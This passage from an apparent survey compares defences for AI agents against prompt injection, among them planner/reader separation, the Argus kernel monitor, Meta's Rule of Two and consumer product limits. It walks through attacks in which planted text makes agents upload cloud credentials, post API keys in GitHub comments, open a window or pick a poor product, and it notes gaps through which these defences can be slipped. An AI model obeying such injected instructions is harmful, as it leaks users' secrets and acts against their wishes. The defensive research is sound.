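Keeping raw text out of the main agent's context provides much of the protection. In tasks with four tool calls and no defense, an injection succeeded 61 percent of the time if it arrived at the first call, but 6 percent if it arrived at the third. An early injection has more chances to affect the agent.

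Wen and colleagues admit that a field for a name can also hold an instruction. The software checks that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard data format, but doesn't enforce the list of fields. The main agent's own tool calls are also not checked against the user's request. A stronger attacker, such as ASPIRE, might do better than the ones in this test. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes a similar compromise by having one agent explore untrusted text and pass limited hints to another that acts.

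### Enforcement in the operating system

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever it opens a file or connects to a server. Argus, which Kashyap and colleagues published in November 2026, checks these requests on Linux, however an injected instruction was worded. In their main example, a file tells a coding agent to upload the user's cloud credentials:

1. The user asks the agent to fix a failing test in a project folder. Argus allows changes in that folder. The administrator has also approved a site for downloading software packages.
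2. The agent reads the malicious file and runs a command that opens the credentials.
3. Argus allows the read but marks the process as having handled sensitive data. The mark spreads to any process that receives the data.
4. Another command tries to connect to the attacker's server, and Argus pauses it.
5. The user's request doesn't mention this server. A separate language model also judges that the upload doesn't fit the task.
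6. Argus ends that command, and the agent continues with the test.

A marked process can send data, even to a site on the administrator's list, only if the destination comes from the user's request or the judging model approves. This prevents some leaks through permitted sites, but if the user has asked the agent to work on GitHub, the agent may still leak a stolen key in a GitHub comment.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with Argus | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed with Argus |
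|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |

The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs. Argus was good at stopping credential theft and malicious commands, but for three of the models it stopped only 20 to 47 percent of attacks through files, search results and web pages. Those attacks use the same operations as ordinary work, so the judging model often has to decide, and it can make mistakes.

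### Where the Rule of Two is too strict or too loose

Meta's Rule of Two helps developers choose which limits to place on an agent. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, having no access to private data, or writing only to trusted recipients. If it needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check must supervise it.

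The Rule of Two can be too strict. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The agent has all three properties, but a stranger who injects an order to send the calendar gains nothing they couldn't get by asking. If the agent also holds a password reset code, an attacker can use an injection to steal the code, which the agent wouldn't reveal on request. The Rule of Two requires supervision for both agents, although only the one with the code has a leak to prevent.

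The rule can also be too loose. Willison said that an agent can do harm without private data, and *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) shows that a team of agents can break the rule even if each member follows it, because they pass text to each other. The paper's method checks for any agent that can change something and can receive both untrusted text and private data through the team.

Meta allows an agent to browse the web first and open internal systems later, once it can no longer communicate. This resembles Dongol's case, in which the system removes the sending tool after the agent reads the email and before it reads the secret. Meta's sequence is safe only if the agent had nothing private in its memory while browsing, which may not be true of a personal assistant.

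### Three attacks compared

The table below compares how the designs handle three attacks. In the first, an attacker uses a calendar title to instruct a home assistant to open a window. In the second, an attacker uses a pull request title to instruct a coding agent to post an API key in a comment. In the third, a seller uses a web page to instruct a shopping agent to choose a poor camera within the user's $50 limit. No study has tested all combinations of design and attack, so the entries are predictions based on how each design works.

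| Design | Calendar title | Pull request title | Product page | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Stopped if the assistant can't use home devices after reading the calendar | Stopped if the agent can't reach the key | Not stopped | Requests that combine several services |
| Key broker | Not stopped | Key protected, but the agent can still misuse it | Card number protected, but not the choice | Little |
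| Destination list | Not stopped | Not stopped, because GitHub is on the list | Not stopped | Open-ended browsing |
| Logged out | Stopped, because the agent can't read the calendar | Comment stopped, but the key may reach a log | Purchase stopped, but not bad advice | Anything that needs an account |
| Confirmation | Stopped if the user understands the question | Stopped if somebody checks the comment | Probably not stopped, because the user wants a camera | Unattended work |
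| CaMeL | Stopped | Stopped if the plan can't read secrets | Not stopped | Tasks that can't be planned in advance |
| Numbers and choices | Stopped | Stopped | Reviews limited to scores, but the seller's text gets through | Tasks that need written explanations |
| AgentSys | Usually stopped | Usually stopped | Choice can still be influenced | Little, but it costs more to run |
| Argus | Not stopped if the command goes through a permitted online service | Upload to a strange server stopped, but perhaps not a comment | Not stopped | A few legitimate commands |
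| Rule of Two | Needs supervision if the window counts as sensitive | Needs supervision, or an agent without secrets | Needs supervision if the agent holds a card | Unattended work |

Separating planning from reading also protects against delayed tool invocation. When the user says "thanks", the planner still hasn't read the calendar title, so it hasn't seen the instruction to open the window. For agents that handle pull requests, a simpler combination should work well: no shell access, a broker for the model's API key, and a GitHub token that can only post comments.

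The product page is the hardest to defend against, because the user did ask the agent to buy a camera. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that an agent must read data to make decisions, so the data can influence its judgement without containing an instruction. A payment token can limit how much the user loses, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing a bad camera.

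### When the task is to follow outside instructions

Some requests leave the choice of action to outside text. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks by how much they leave open:

- **Nothing:** "Change my address", followed by the new address.
- **The details:** pay the bill in a file, where the file gives the amount and payee.
- **The action itself:** do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

*AutoDojo* found that defences work less well when a request leaves more for outside text to specify. If a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list, the planner has to read the list to write a useful plan, which exposes it to anything an attacker has added. Willison's original example for the two-model design has the same problem, since it asks an assistant to update a to-do list with the action items in an email from Julia.

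The system can limit the risk of that request by allowing only one kind of action, adding items to the list. The quarantined model extracts the items and the planner adds them, so the worst an attacker can do is add a false item. That item could still cause harm if another agent later carries out everything on the list.

For open-ended lists, a developer could offer a short menu of actions that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft or setting a reminder. For anything else, the user would have to approve the exact action. The user would then do some of the work they wanted to delegate, but the system can't otherwise distinguish Julia's requests from an attacker's. Checking that the email came from Julia helps only if no attacker has taken over her account or written text that she forwards.

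A 2025 paper on design patterns for agents openly accepts a loss of capability in exchange for security, aiming to stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

### What products have adopted

Makers of consumer agents have mostly kept an ordinary agent loop and added limits around it, such as Atlas's logged-out mode, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, Gemini's confirmations and Comet's site blocking. None of these limits keeps all outside text away from the planner.

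OpenClaw can run tool calls in separate containers, which restrict access to the rest of the computer. Sophos notes that users have to turn this on, and that OpenClaw's documentation says it is "not a perfect security boundary". In August 2026, OpenAI advised companies to use short-lived credentials and keep long-lived ones outside the agent's context, but its guide doesn't state which OpenAI products do this.

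Designs like CaMeL have spread slowly, perhaps because developers have to rebuild their agents to use them. Kashyap and colleagues point out that a developer would have to replace the software that runs the agent's tool calls. Argus can be added to an existing agent without changing its code, but it needs a Linux machine and an administrator to install it. It therefore wouldn't help someone whose assistant runs on a phone or on the maker's servers.
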